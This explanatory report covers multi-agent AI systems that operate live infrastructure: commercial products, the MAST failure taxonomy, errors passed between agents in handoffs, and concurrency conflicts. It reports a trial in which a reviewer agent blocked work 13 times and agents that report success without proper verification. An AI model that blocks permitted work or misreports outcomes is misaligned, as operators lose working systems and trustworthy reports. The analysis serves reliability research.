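# Multi-agent AI systems controlling live infrastructure: how they fail, why they are hard to debug, and how to experiment safely

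## What the agents are, what they control and how they are arranged

Multi-agent AI systems for infrastructure are groups of language-model programs that read logs, look for faults and issue commands to the machines, databases and networks behind an online service. Each program is an agent, a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it marks its task as done. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they divide a task, exchange messages or act on the same resources.

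For decades, engineers have used scripts and command lines to keep services available, a job known as operations or site reliability engineering (SRE). Agents now use the same command lines, sometimes with the same permissions as the engineers, and their commands take effect immediately in production, the environment that serves real users. Most of the well-documented losses so far involve one agent working alone, and there is less evidence about several agents working on one live system.

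### One command, from the model to the cluster

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program called the harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or call a program interface. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. The model reads the output, reasons in text about what to do next and replies again. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. The agent can observe the outside world only through tool calls, and each result shows the state at the time of the call.

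Suppose an agent has to move a shop's checkout service to version 2.4. The service runs on a cluster, a group of machines that work as one system under Kubernetes, software that places and restarts programs on them. Kubernetes starts each program from an image, a package that holds the program and everything it needs, and runs every copy in a small unit, the pod. A deployment is the record of which image to run and in how many copies. The agent requests this command:

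`kubectl set image deployment/checkout app=checkout:2.4 -n shop`

1. The harness passes the line to a shell, which starts kubectl, the standard command-line client for Kubernetes. Kubectl looks in a local settings file for the address of the cluster and the credential to use. The command itself names no cluster. The same line changes production or staging (the copy that engineers use for trials), depending on that file.
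2. Kubectl sends a patch request to the cluster's API server, the one entrance for all changes. The server checks the credential, then checks whether this account may patch deployments in the namespace "shop", a named compartment of the cluster. It applies any further rules that the administrators have set and writes the new record to its database.
3. The server confirms the write, kubectl prints a line reporting that the image has changed, and the harness hands that line to the model.

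Version 2.4 may not be running anywhere yet, because Kubernetes has confirmed only the change to the record. Other parts of Kubernetes then detect that the running pods differ from the record, and they start pods with the new image and retire the old ones in batches. If no image with that tag exists, the new pods fail to start and the rollout stalls, with most of the old pods still serving customers. If the image exists, starts normally and passes its health checks but contains the wrong program, Kubernetes replaces every pod. The model receives the same success message in both cases. It has to make another call, such as `kubectl rollout status`, to learn whether the rollout finished, and that call would still report success if the program were the wrong one.

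### Why a wrong declaration spreads

Kubernetes consists largely of control loops. A controller reads the declared state, compares it with the actual state, takes a step to narrow the gap and repeats. If the declared state calls for three copies of the checkout service and a machine running one of them dies, a controller starts a replacement. If an engineer deletes a pod by hand, the controller replaces that too. If an agent declares zero copies, the controller stops all three, because it cannot distinguish a planned shutdown from a mistake.

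A mistaken declaration can do damage more widely than a mistaken command on a single server, because it goes into a database that many controllers watch. Each controller then does its job correctly. One swaps the pods, another redirects network traffic to the new ones, and a third may rent more machines if the new version needs more processing power. The cluster carries out the agent's one request everywhere it applies, and keeps doing so after the agent has reported success and stopped.

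Infrastructure as code extends the idea to the layer below, which includes networks, databases and virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). Engineers describe the machines and settings they want in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates or changes the real ones to match. Terraform keeps a state file that records which real object belongs to which entry in those files. The command `terraform plan` compares the files and the state file with the current state of the infrastructure, as reported by the cloud provider, and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, while `terraform apply` makes those changes.

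Terraform acts on errors in either record. When an entry is missing from the files but remains in the state file, Terraform plans to destroy the object. When the state file itself is missing, Terraform has no record of the existing machines and plans to build a second set. Unlike a Kubernetes controller, Terraform acts only when run, so a wrong entry can sit in the files for days until a colleague, a scheduled job or another agent runs the next apply for an unrelated reason. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also describes cases in which a change in one Terraform stack (a set of files with its own state) silently breaks an application in another. The team that sees the symptoms often does not own the stack that caused them.

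An agent could perform many kinds of operations through the Kubernetes interface. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) sorts them into seven categories: reading, writing, deleting, executing commands inside containers, checking permissions, scaling and restarting, and a mixed group of advanced operations such as approving certificates. An agent could do even more in a cloud account. According to *Execute mitigations*, a manual page for Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, the agent can run any command that a person could run in the Azure command-line tool, on any type of resource.

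### Chains, supervisors and peers

In a chain, one agent finishes its part of the work and passes the result to the next. Passing a task, plan or finding between agents is called a handoff. Incident work divides easily this way, since somebody has to sort the alarms before investigating, and investigate before repairing. Amazon's operations product, AWS DevOps Agent, has the same three parts. According to AWS News' *How AWS DevOps Agent uses multi-agent reasoning to find root causes* (2026), triage groups related alarms, investigation tests several competing explanations against the evidence, and mitigation writes a repair plan. The product is not a pure chain, because it also has a lead agent that acts as "incident commander" over the rest, as a member of the development team explains in AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product*.

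KubeIntellect, a research system from the University of Bologna that lets an administrator manage a Kubernetes cluster in plain English, has a lead agent of this kind, called a supervisor. A separate module first screens each request and rejects, for instance, a read-only user's request to create pods. The supervisor, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, then routes the work among ten specialist agents. Nine handle particular kinds of operation, such as logs, metrics, deletion and lifecycle (scaling and restarting). The tenth writes new tools in Python when no existing tool fits. When asked to list all pods and identify those with errors, the supervisor first calls the configuration agent, which lists the pods and saves the list in a shared store. It then calls the logs agent, which searches each pod's logs for error patterns, and combines the findings into an answer.

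Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini tested the system with 200 requests on a four-node cluster that held 170 pods. No tool existed for 77 of the requests. The code-writing agent produced a working tool for 63 of these and failed on the other 14 after three retries. The paper gives the success rate for creating tools as 93%, but 63 out of 77 is 82%. The 93% matches the share of all requests that did not end in one of these failures (186 of 200). About 30 other requests needed several agents in sequence, and the paper reports valid answers for all of them. It does not separate requests that changed the cluster from those that only read from it, or compare the system with a single agent that has all the tools. The test shows that a supervisor can route everyday requests, but not whether dividing the work among ten agents made it safer or more accurate.

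In a peer arrangement, no agent is in charge. In a public preview in December 2026, New Relic, a monitoring company, connected its Autopilot agent to AWS DevOps Agent. According to DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution*, during an incident Autopilot shares application metrics and traces, and the AWS agent shares histories of account activity and access policies. Microsoft has announced similar links between its Azure agent and those of PagerDuty and NeuBird. Agents can also become peers without anyone planning it. If one team runs an agent to cut costs, another runs one to keep response times low, and both agents have write access to the same cluster, they form a multi-agent system even though they can't communicate directly.

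### What several agents gain and cost

The usual argument for dividing work among agents is specialisation. An agent that handles only logs needs few tools and short instructions, so the model has fewer wrong options and more room for the logs. AWS also argues that on-call engineers tend to form a theory, find one piece of evidence for it and stop looking, and that a system that pursues several explanations at once and challenges each of them should make this mistake less often. The habit is familiar, but AWS is defending its own design. Working on several explanations in parallel also saves time. This is easiest while the agents only read, because two agents can read the same log without interfering with each other but may conflict if they change the same deployment.

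Another reason is that agents can have separate permissions. Each KubeIntellect agent has its own service account, an identity inside the cluster with a fixed set of rights, so the cluster can refuse a deletion that comes from the logs agent, whatever its model has requested. However, the supervisor can still send the request to the deletion agent. Separate identities also help show which agent acted, because agents that share a credential appear as a single actor in the cluster's own records. In December 2026, Amazon announced AWS IAM for Agents, which, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

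This arrangement also adds delay, demands people's attention and can lose information. In the KubeIntellect test, a supervisor decision took 0.4 seconds on average and a specialist's turn 2.6 seconds, while the tool that did the work on the cluster took 0.1 seconds. Writing the code for a new tool took 8.4 seconds. People also had to step in often, as 40 of the 200 requests needed clarification at the start and 118 agent responses led to a further question or a request for approval. Because the agents share memory, earlier versions of the system also answered from outdated metrics that an agent had stored. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini report that they fixed this with new rules for discarding old entries and changes to the prompts and routing, and that it did not recur in the test.

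### What runs in production in late 2026

Operations agents are now ordinary commercial products. AWS (2026) made DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026, and the agent also investigates applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on customers' own machines. According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent can investigate systems on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and its connections to Google start with read access. The important difference between the products is what they may change, both overall and by default.

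AWS built DevOps Agent to diagnose problems. AWS says the agent operates through a read-only role, and tells customers in its security guide to grant only the read permissions that investigations need. On Kubernetes clusters, the agent receives a view-only policy that customers can limit to particular namespaces, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a case in which a firewall starts to block legitimate traffic and an alarm triggers the agent automatically. The agent reads the firewall logs, the routing tables and the record of recent configuration changes, works out the likely cause and presents a repair plan, which a person then reviews.

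AWS expanded what its agent can do during 2026. In June AWS (2026) previewed a feature that lets the agent review and test code changes before they reach production. By August customers could also let it carry out repairs, using an option called agent actions. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, published by the software firm Classmethod, reports that the option was off until an administrator registered a special role and then enabled the feature. Even then an operator had to approve every write, and the agent's permissions during execution covered only the approved operations. In November AWS let customers connect a whole organisational unit at once instead of adding accounts one by one, which widens what one agent can see. A successor, AWS Ops Agent, became generally available in December. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database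 Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that the new agent can help to resolve issues as well as investigate them, but the article does not give its default permissions.

Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for Azure SRE Agent, which can make changes to Azure infrastructure. In Review mode the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks override this with their own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. A team that creates a response plan for production and leaves that setting unchanged therefore gets an agent that acts without asking, although the same page recommends Review for production incidents. Review mode requires approval only for infrastructure operations. In either mode,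 the agent can send emails and chat messages and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds further controls.

An agent's permissions also limit what it can do. According to Microsoft, an agent whose own identity holds only the Reader role must ask an administrator for authorisation before it can restart anything, even in Autonomous mode. Whether the Autonomous default matters in practice therefore depends on which role the customer assigned at the start. Microsoft advises starting with Review, watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and switching to Autonomous only for the kinds of repair that the team has consistently approved.

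It is harder to establish how many organisations have made that switch. In June 2026 Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, placed agents that find and fix problems "in the early adopter/early majority stage". Her remark, in TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*, was about agents that repair security flaws, a related field. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines' chief architect, Brittany Doncaster, said at Amazon's conference in December that the airline's agents still worked under human supervision.

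## How mistakes pass from one agent to the next

When several agents split the work on an incident, each one relies mostly on what the previous agent wrote. It can't easily tell a wrong finding from a right one, because both are stated confidently. A mistake can therefore pass through several agents and lead to a wrong command, even if every agent after the first did its own part competently.

### What a handoff loses

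*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora et al., 2026) describes a fault that could easily lead to this kind of mistake. In an online shop, a front end calls a gateway, the gateway calls a processor, and the processor calls a database. A flash sale brings a surge of customers. Each service passes on slightly more load than it receives, partly because it retries failed requests, and eventually the database runs out of memory. The failure spreads back up the chain and sets off an alarm at the gateway. The database log contains an out-of-memory error, which is a common root cause, but the database itself hasn't changed and the real cause is the surge in traffic.

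Suppose that a chain of agents handles the alarm.

1. The investigation agent reads several hundred lines of logs and finds the memory error. It writes: "Database out of memory at 14:10, probably the cause of the gateway errors. Traffic not checked."
2. A supervisor condenses this for the next agent: "Root cause: database out of memory."
3. The repair agent receives the summary without the logs. The sentence sits in its prompt beside the task description, like any other fact, so the agent restarts the database. The errors stop for a minute, and then the traffic fills the memory again.

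The supervisor dropped the word "probably" and the note about what nobody had checked. Such details tend to get lost in summaries because they add nothing to the finding, but here they were the repair agent's only reason to recheck it.

Jha and colleagues found a similar loss inside single agents. A long investigation does not fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the agent has to condense its evidence before it knows which details will matter. Agents also tend to keep their early conclusions. When the researchers led agents through the evidence in a better order, from symptoms towards causes, the score for reaching the right diagnosis in most repeated runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model, although the agents received no new information. A handoff probably makes both problems worse, because the next agent starts with the conclusion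 but not the evidence.

A word can also change meaning as it passes between agents. In an invented example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an agent that runs a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. Kubernetes can likewise report a rollout as successful when it deployed the wrong program. Reid and colleagues argue that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed result as a valid premise, whereas a human colleague might question an implausible number. Their report does not measure how often this happens.

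Experimental evidence is limited. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Jha and colleagues tried a handoff that lets the model express uncertainty. An ordinary program keeps the record of the investigation and asks the model about one component at a time. The model must label the component healthy, the origin of the fault, a symptom, or "defer" if the evidence is inconclusive. If a label changes, the program sends the new label to the neighbouring components and asks the model to reconsider them. In the flash-sale example, the database first looks like the origin and later becomes a symptom. On a score that rewards consistently correct diagnoses,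 this design did seven times better on average than ordinary agents. However, the design changed the tools, the control of the investigation and the messages together, so the result does not show how much the messages contributed.

### Four agents and two idle machines

An informal experiment with real infrastructure tools shows these problems. DevOps Coach summarises another author's account of it in *Can Four LLM‑Powered Agents Build a Real Kubernetes Cluster Without Human Help?* The goal was to turn two idle mini-PCs into a production-ready Kubernetes cluster that would run a small test application and survive the failure of a component. Both PCs ran Proxmox, software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones.

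The experimenter gave each of the four agents a role. The architect wrote plans and documents but could not run commands. The builder ran Terraform, remote shell commands and Ansible, a tool that configures machines over the network. The security reviewer had read-only access for its audits, and the tester ran health checks. All four posted to one shared message channel and addressed each other by name. To save money, the experimenter used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 56 sessions cost about $15, or 27 cents each.

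On the first day, the builder tried to use a Terraform plug-in for Proxmox under a made-up name. It also tried to request a security audit with a tool it had not been given. These inventions are fairly easy to catch because Terraform returns an error when it can't find a plug-in, and the harness does the same for a tool. No program checks whether a finding in a message to another agent is invented.

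**Loops.** The builder had also saved its settings in a file with the wrong extension, so Terraform tried to read them as configuration and failed. The builder saved files and ran Terraform more than 20 times without making progress. It eventually found the right file name but left the broken file in place, so the error continued because Terraform reads every configuration file in a folder.

On the second day, the agents got stuck in a longer loop. The security reviewer found sensitive data in Terraform's state file. It ordered a stop and demanded that the builder delete the file, replace the credentials, clean the project's version history and move the state to remote storage. The builder complied, but Terraform created the file again on its next run, and the reviewer ordered another stop. This happened 13 times, and the agents spent about seven hours on compliance documents instead of virtual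 machines.

The reviewer's objection was reasonable because state files often contain passwords. Remote storage is the usual remedy and would probably have ended the loop, but the summary does not explain why it didn't. The agents' eight-message memory may have contributed, since an agent may no longer have had the earlier stops in its context. Deleting the file did little harm while there were no virtual machines to track. On a live system, the same instruction could have led Terraform to build a second set of machines.

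**Lost requirements.** The architect rewrote the file that held the user's requirements until it said only that the user had a two-node Proxmox cluster. The requirements for Kubernetes, high availability, incoming web traffic and new credentials were gone, and later plans concentrated on more than 900 lines of firewall rules. The agents could no longer check the plan against the user's request, because the architect had overwritten the original file and the conversation soon moved beyond the eight messages they could see. Keeping the request in a file that no agent can edit would have prevented this loss.

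The builder made some progress from the third day to the fifth, after changes that included the correct plug-in name and higher step limits. It connected to both machines, got Terraform to start and wrote configuration scripts for Ansible. One template then treated an IP address as a list of characters and produced a separate firewall rule for each character. The builder recognised the error and suggested a fix, but a person had to apply it.

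The agents also got stuck repeating the same exchanges. Sometimes the architect proposed a plan, the reviewer approved it, and the architect submitted the same plan again. At other times the builder reported an error, the architect wrote a new plan, the reviewer checked it, and the builder received the same faulty instruction. Agents also offered the user menus of three or four codes, which left the user to route messages between them.

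In another failure, the architect's private reasoning appeared in the shared channel, and the builder acted on these unfinished thoughts instead of waiting for a decision. A bug in the software that connected the agents caused the leak. Google's Gemini models had written that software, and Anthropic's Claude later found 13 structural bugs in it, including one that exposed the experimenter's OpenAI key.

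These bugs make it hard to tell how much of the trouble came from dividing the work among agents. The experiment was one informal trial with a small model and a very short memory, and it had no comparison run with a single agent or a stronger model. The summary does not report a finished cluster. The trial is a useful record of how such failures can unfold, but it doesn't show how common they are.

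### Reviewers that approve everything or block everything

The security reviewer in the Proxmox trial was too strict about the state file and too lenient about the plan, which it kept approving. DevOps Coach suggests that such an agent needs a calibrated idea of the real threats, because with fixed rules it will either approve everything or constantly block work.

An automated gate can also fail in both directions, by letting bad changes through and by blocking good ones. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate he built for his coding agents. Every change needed a permit, and every permit needed a proof file that pointed to passing tests. The agents supplied all of this and the tests passed, but no test checked whether the web page opened without crashing. The gate later blocked an urgent repair. It was checking for permits and proof files, which had little to do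 with whether a change was good or bad.

Unlike a gate, a second agent can review the change itself, but it may miss the same things as the worker if both run on the same model. Reid and colleagues point out that copies of one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like strong confirmation. Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies share much of their training data and many design features.

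Agents that see each other's answers may also drift towards the majority, even when none of them started out very confident. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, one group of agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view had disappeared. Collecting every agent's answer before sharing any of them would reduce this pressure. It would not catch anything they had all missed from the start. That takes a different kind of check, such as a test against the running system.

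Sycophancy (agreeing in order to please) and refusal to revise may be fairly rare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, and these two are among the rarest. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer that never notices an error has no disagreement to suppress, so its failure would probably get another label.

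### How errors add up

Suppose that a task takes ten steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. A reviewer that catches and corrects some of the errors improves this. With an error rate *e* per step, a catch rate *c* and *n* steps, the probability of success is:

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

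A reviewer that catches 80% of errors reduces the error rate per step from 5% to 1%. One that catches only 20%, because it shares the worker's blind spots, reduces it to 4%. Both catch rates are hypothetical.

| Reviewer | Errors left per step | All 10 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 36% |
| Catches 20% | 4% | 66% | 44% |
| Catches 80% | 1% | 90% | 82% |

A second reviewer that also catches 80% of errors, independently of the first, would raise the ten-step figure from 90% to 98%. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 90% despite the extra work.

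Reviewers also reject correct steps. A reviewer that rejects 5% of them has a 40% chance of interrupting a flawless ten-step task at least once. An interruption does little harm if the worker can explain itself and move on, but in the Proxmox trial each stop led to the next.

The calculation assumes that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that starts from a wrong premise will often get several later steps wrong too. The 60% can therefore be too low. If the average error rate stays at 5% per step but the errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs have no errors. In the extreme case, where every run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95% of runs succeed. But the bad runs then contain many more errors, and on live infrastructure a run with six wrong commands is harder to repair than a run with one.

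The 60% doesn't require independence if the 95% is the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right, and if that chance is the same at every step. In practice the chance varies, since reading a log is easier than finding a root cause. Agents also recover from some errors, for example when a command fails with a clear message.

Independence is a riskier assumption for the reviewer. The formula gives every error the same chance of being caught, but a reviewer with the worker's blind spots is least likely to catch the errors that the worker is most likely to make. A team that measures the catch rate on errors it planted may therefore overestimate the share of the worker's own mistakes that the reviewer will catch.

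### Which failures are common

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most widely used list of multi-agent failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST sorts failures into 14 types, or modes, in three groups. The shares below come from the April 2025 version of the paper.

| Group | Failure modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | ignoring the task instructions; acting outside the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | 41.8% |
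| Misalignment between agents | restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning | 36.9% |
| Verification | stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | 21.3% |

Much of what went wrong in the Proxmox trial fits this table. The builder repeated steps, the architect strayed from the task, and no agent asked the user whether Kubernetes still mattered.

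*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its taxonomy on an analysis of 150 traces, the ordered records of agent runs, according to its abstract. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between human annotators, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The first score was 0.24, so they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until it rose to 0.88. People who have worked through the definitions together can evidently apply them consistently, but the low first score suggests that newcomers might not.

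A language model then labelled a larger set of traces, and its labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77. The public dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the breakdown across all these traces relies on the model's labels. This reliance matters most for the detailed failure modes. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models disagreed about the specific cause of failure even when they judged the same final answers against the same reference answers.

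A newer split attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment and 23.5% to verification. These figures are probably an update from MAST itself. Jha and colleagues present them as the result of their own runs, but those runs had only one agent, and the figures include failures such as ignoring another agent's input, which require at least two. Both versions rank the three groups in the same order.

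MAST has other limits for anyone who runs live systems. The traces come from older models such as GPT-4o, and the tasks were mostly programming and question answering, where a mistake leads to a wrong answer rather than an outage. The shares count every failure equally, regardless of damage, so a repeated log query counts as much as a wrong deletion. MAST also has no category for two agents changing the same resource at the same time.

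The agents in these traces also shared a workspace and a central coordinating program. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of MAST's 14 failure modes do not arise when each agent keeps its own context, and other failures appear only when agents work for different parties or hold private information. MAST therefore describes a supervisor with specialist agents, such as KubeIntellect, better than it describes the link between New Relic's agent and Amazon's.

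### The same labels applied to IT operations

Sebin, Jha and colleagues applied MAST to operations work in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (February 2026). They used it to label 310 traces of an agent that diagnosed Kubernetes faults in incidents from IBM's ITBench test suite. They compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with two models whose weights are public, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

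Despite the taxonomy's name, each run used one agent, so mistakes could not pass to another. Jha and colleagues, who appear to describe the same runs, report that the agent worked offline on read-only copies of incident data and could not change a cluster. The study shows how errors build up within one agent's run, where each step also relies on the one before.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
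|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average share of true root causes found | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Runs that lost the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Gemini's failed runs usually had only a few problems, and it often failed because it settled on an answer without checking it properly. In GPT-OSS-120B's runs, a small early mismatch between reasoning and action often led the agent to stray from its instructions and eventually from the task. As the traces grew longer, it sometimes lost track of the alarms it was supposed to investigate. In 92% of its failed runs, Kimi K2 identified the right next step but then ran a different or redundant command. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it stopped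 investigating the incident, often to debug its own scripts after a minor tool error. On average, the failed runs of all three models contained several failure modes, a clustering that the simple arithmetic leaves out.

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. The "52 percent increase" they report for Gemini is a difference of 52 percentage points, between 14% and 66%, which is more than fourfold. But part of the link follows from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and accepts it has necessarily verified it incorrectly. The label therefore often shows that a run failed without explaining why. Sebin and colleagues also classify incorrect verification inconsistently, first as a fatal failure and later as a recoverable one.

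Repetition was a poor warning sign of failure. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, and Gemini repeated steps more often when it succeeded (71% of runs) than when it failed (59%). Sebin and colleagues explain that engineers may also query a metric several times to see whether a service is stabilizing. But when Jha and colleagues examined exact repeats of a tool call, they found that nearly all were failed calls the agent had retried without correcting. They found no case in which an agent learned something new by returning to old data. A loop detector should therefore look for the same call failing in the same way, because one that only counts repeated steps would also stop useful work.

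To deal with false confidence, Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm or a metric that has returned to normal, before it lets an agent finish. They report that in earlier work with MAST, better prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as a fixed procedure for ending a run or an extra agent that reminds the others of the current state, improved it by up to 53%. Those results came from other systems, and nobody has yet shown the same gain for several agents working on a live cluster. A cleared alarm also doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. In the flash-sale example, the gateway alarm could clear for a minute after the restart, long enough for an agent to report success and stop.

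## How agents that each act correctly can break a shared system

Two agents can leave a cluster in a bad state even if they never exchange a message and each does its own task properly. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster.

A faulty rollout had put the wrong image on the geo, profile and reservation deployments. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B separately had to prepare a canary release of geo. A canary is an extra deployment of a service that takes a small share of live traffic, so that a bad release reaches only a few users. B had to look up the image geo was running and create a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image and no running copies yet.

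| Time | Action | State of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty rollout takes effect | Three deployments have the bad image |
| before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair | Unchanged |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | Unchanged |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary with the image it read | Four deployments have the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments on its list | Only geo-canary has the bad image |

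Both agents then reported success. No alarm went off, because the canary had no running copies. The bad image would have reached customers at the next release, when the canary started taking traffic.

The canary ends up with the wrong image only because A and B overlap. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished before A started, A's list would have included the canary as a fourth deployment to repair.

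Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned badly and that a stronger model would not have acted differently. The second claim is slightly too strong. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident, and a more careful agent might have looked at its image. Checking the image would have helped only because B happened to create the canary before A's closing check.

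### Stale reads and lost updates

A stale read is a value that an agent still relies on after someone else has changed it. A's list of deployments became stale at 6.1 seconds, when the canary appeared, and B's record of geo's image became stale at 8.2 seconds. An agent can't detect that a value is stale until it reads again or receives a message about the change, because the old value stays in its context and looks the same as a current one.

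A common precaution is to divide the work so that no two agents write to the same thing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, tells the agents in a team to work on separate sets of files. A and B already followed this rule, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one, but they still conflicted because of what they read.

Separate writes do prevent a different problem, the lost update. Suppose two agents are each adding an address to a firewall list with ten entries. Both read the list, add their own entry, and write back a list of eleven. The second write erases the first agent's entry, and neither agent gets an error. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using a test from the project itself.

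Kubernetes guards against lost updates by giving every object a version number. A client can make its write conditional on that number, so that the API server rejects the write if the object has changed since the client read it. In the canary case both writes would have passed this check, because nobody had changed geo between A's list and A's repair, and geo-canary was new.

Serializability, from database research, is the stricter standard. A set of overlapping tasks is serializable if the outcome matches the result of running them one at a time, in some order. The canary run fails this test because neither order leaves the bad image in place.

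### How long a read has to stay true

A value that an agent reads can go stale at any point before the last action that relies on it. Suppose other people and programs make changes that matter to the agent independently and at random, once every ten minutes on average. The probability of at least one such change within *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

If another agent makes relevant changes at random times, averaging one every ten minutes, the chance of at least one change during a two-minute reasoning step is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. During a ten-millisecond database transaction, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. If an agent relies on its first reading throughout a half-hour task, the chance is 95%. With five such other agents acting independently, the chance during the two-minute step rises from 18% to 63%.

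Real changes tend to come in bursts. At the same average rate, bursts leave more two-minute periods free of changes, so the 18% may be too high for a step at a random time of day. But operations agents often start work in response to an alarm, when engineers and other agents are also making changes. A rate measured over a quiet week will therefore understate the risk during an incident.

### Why locks and retries suit agents badly

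Databases usually enforce serializability in one of two ways. In two-phase locking, a transaction locks everything it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other locks on that item. In optimistic concurrency control, a transaction runs without locks and keeps its changes in a private copy. Before committing them, the database checks whether anything the transaction read has since changed. If nothing has, the database commits the changes. Otherwise, it discards them and restarts the transaction.

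Both methods assume short transactions. A lock held for a few milliseconds causes no noticeable delay, but an agent can hold one for minutes while its model reasons, and an urgent repair may have to wait. Agents also read far more than they need. Listing a whole namespace or searching an entire folder locks many items unrelated to the task.

When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary tasks with locks, A's read lock covered the whole list of deployments, so B could not add a deployment. B held a read lock on geo, so A could not repair it. After about 16 seconds the agents were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The software broke the deadlock by stopping B and discarding its work, and B could not restart until A finished. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds the agents needed when run one after the other.

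The optimistic method took even longer, at 63.7 seconds. B had begun by reading the entire namespace, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B lost about 32 seconds of work, although only one of the repairs affected its task. The method also has a more basic problem on live infrastructure, where an agent can't keep its changes in a private copy. It has to apply a change to the real cluster to test it, and by then other agents can see the change.

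Khan found lower costs than this might suggest. In his tests, locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as running without protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An optimistic method increased token use by about 8% on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. His agents worked on shared text records, and software can hold back or discard a change to text much more easily than a change to a cluster.

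### Checks at the moment of the write

An approach with less overhead is to let the agents work undisturbed and check each write as it happens, but it is hard to choose what to check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot because it has passed validation. An added audit note and a later failed validation would both raise the version number, but only the failed validation would make promotion a mistake. A version check blocks the agent in both cases, while checking whether the snapshot is still valid blocks it only after the failed validation.

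Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of check on sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or revoking a role, reproduced in a PostgreSQL database. Another program changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Neither check let an unsafe write through under the conditions the researchers specified. When the change was harmless, the version check still blocked 80% of the writes, and the condition check blocked none. A version check blocks a write after any change that raises the version number, so the 80% depends on the researchers' mix of harmless changes and could be quite different on a real cluster.

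The condition check protects only against hazards that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover, and the check missed all five.

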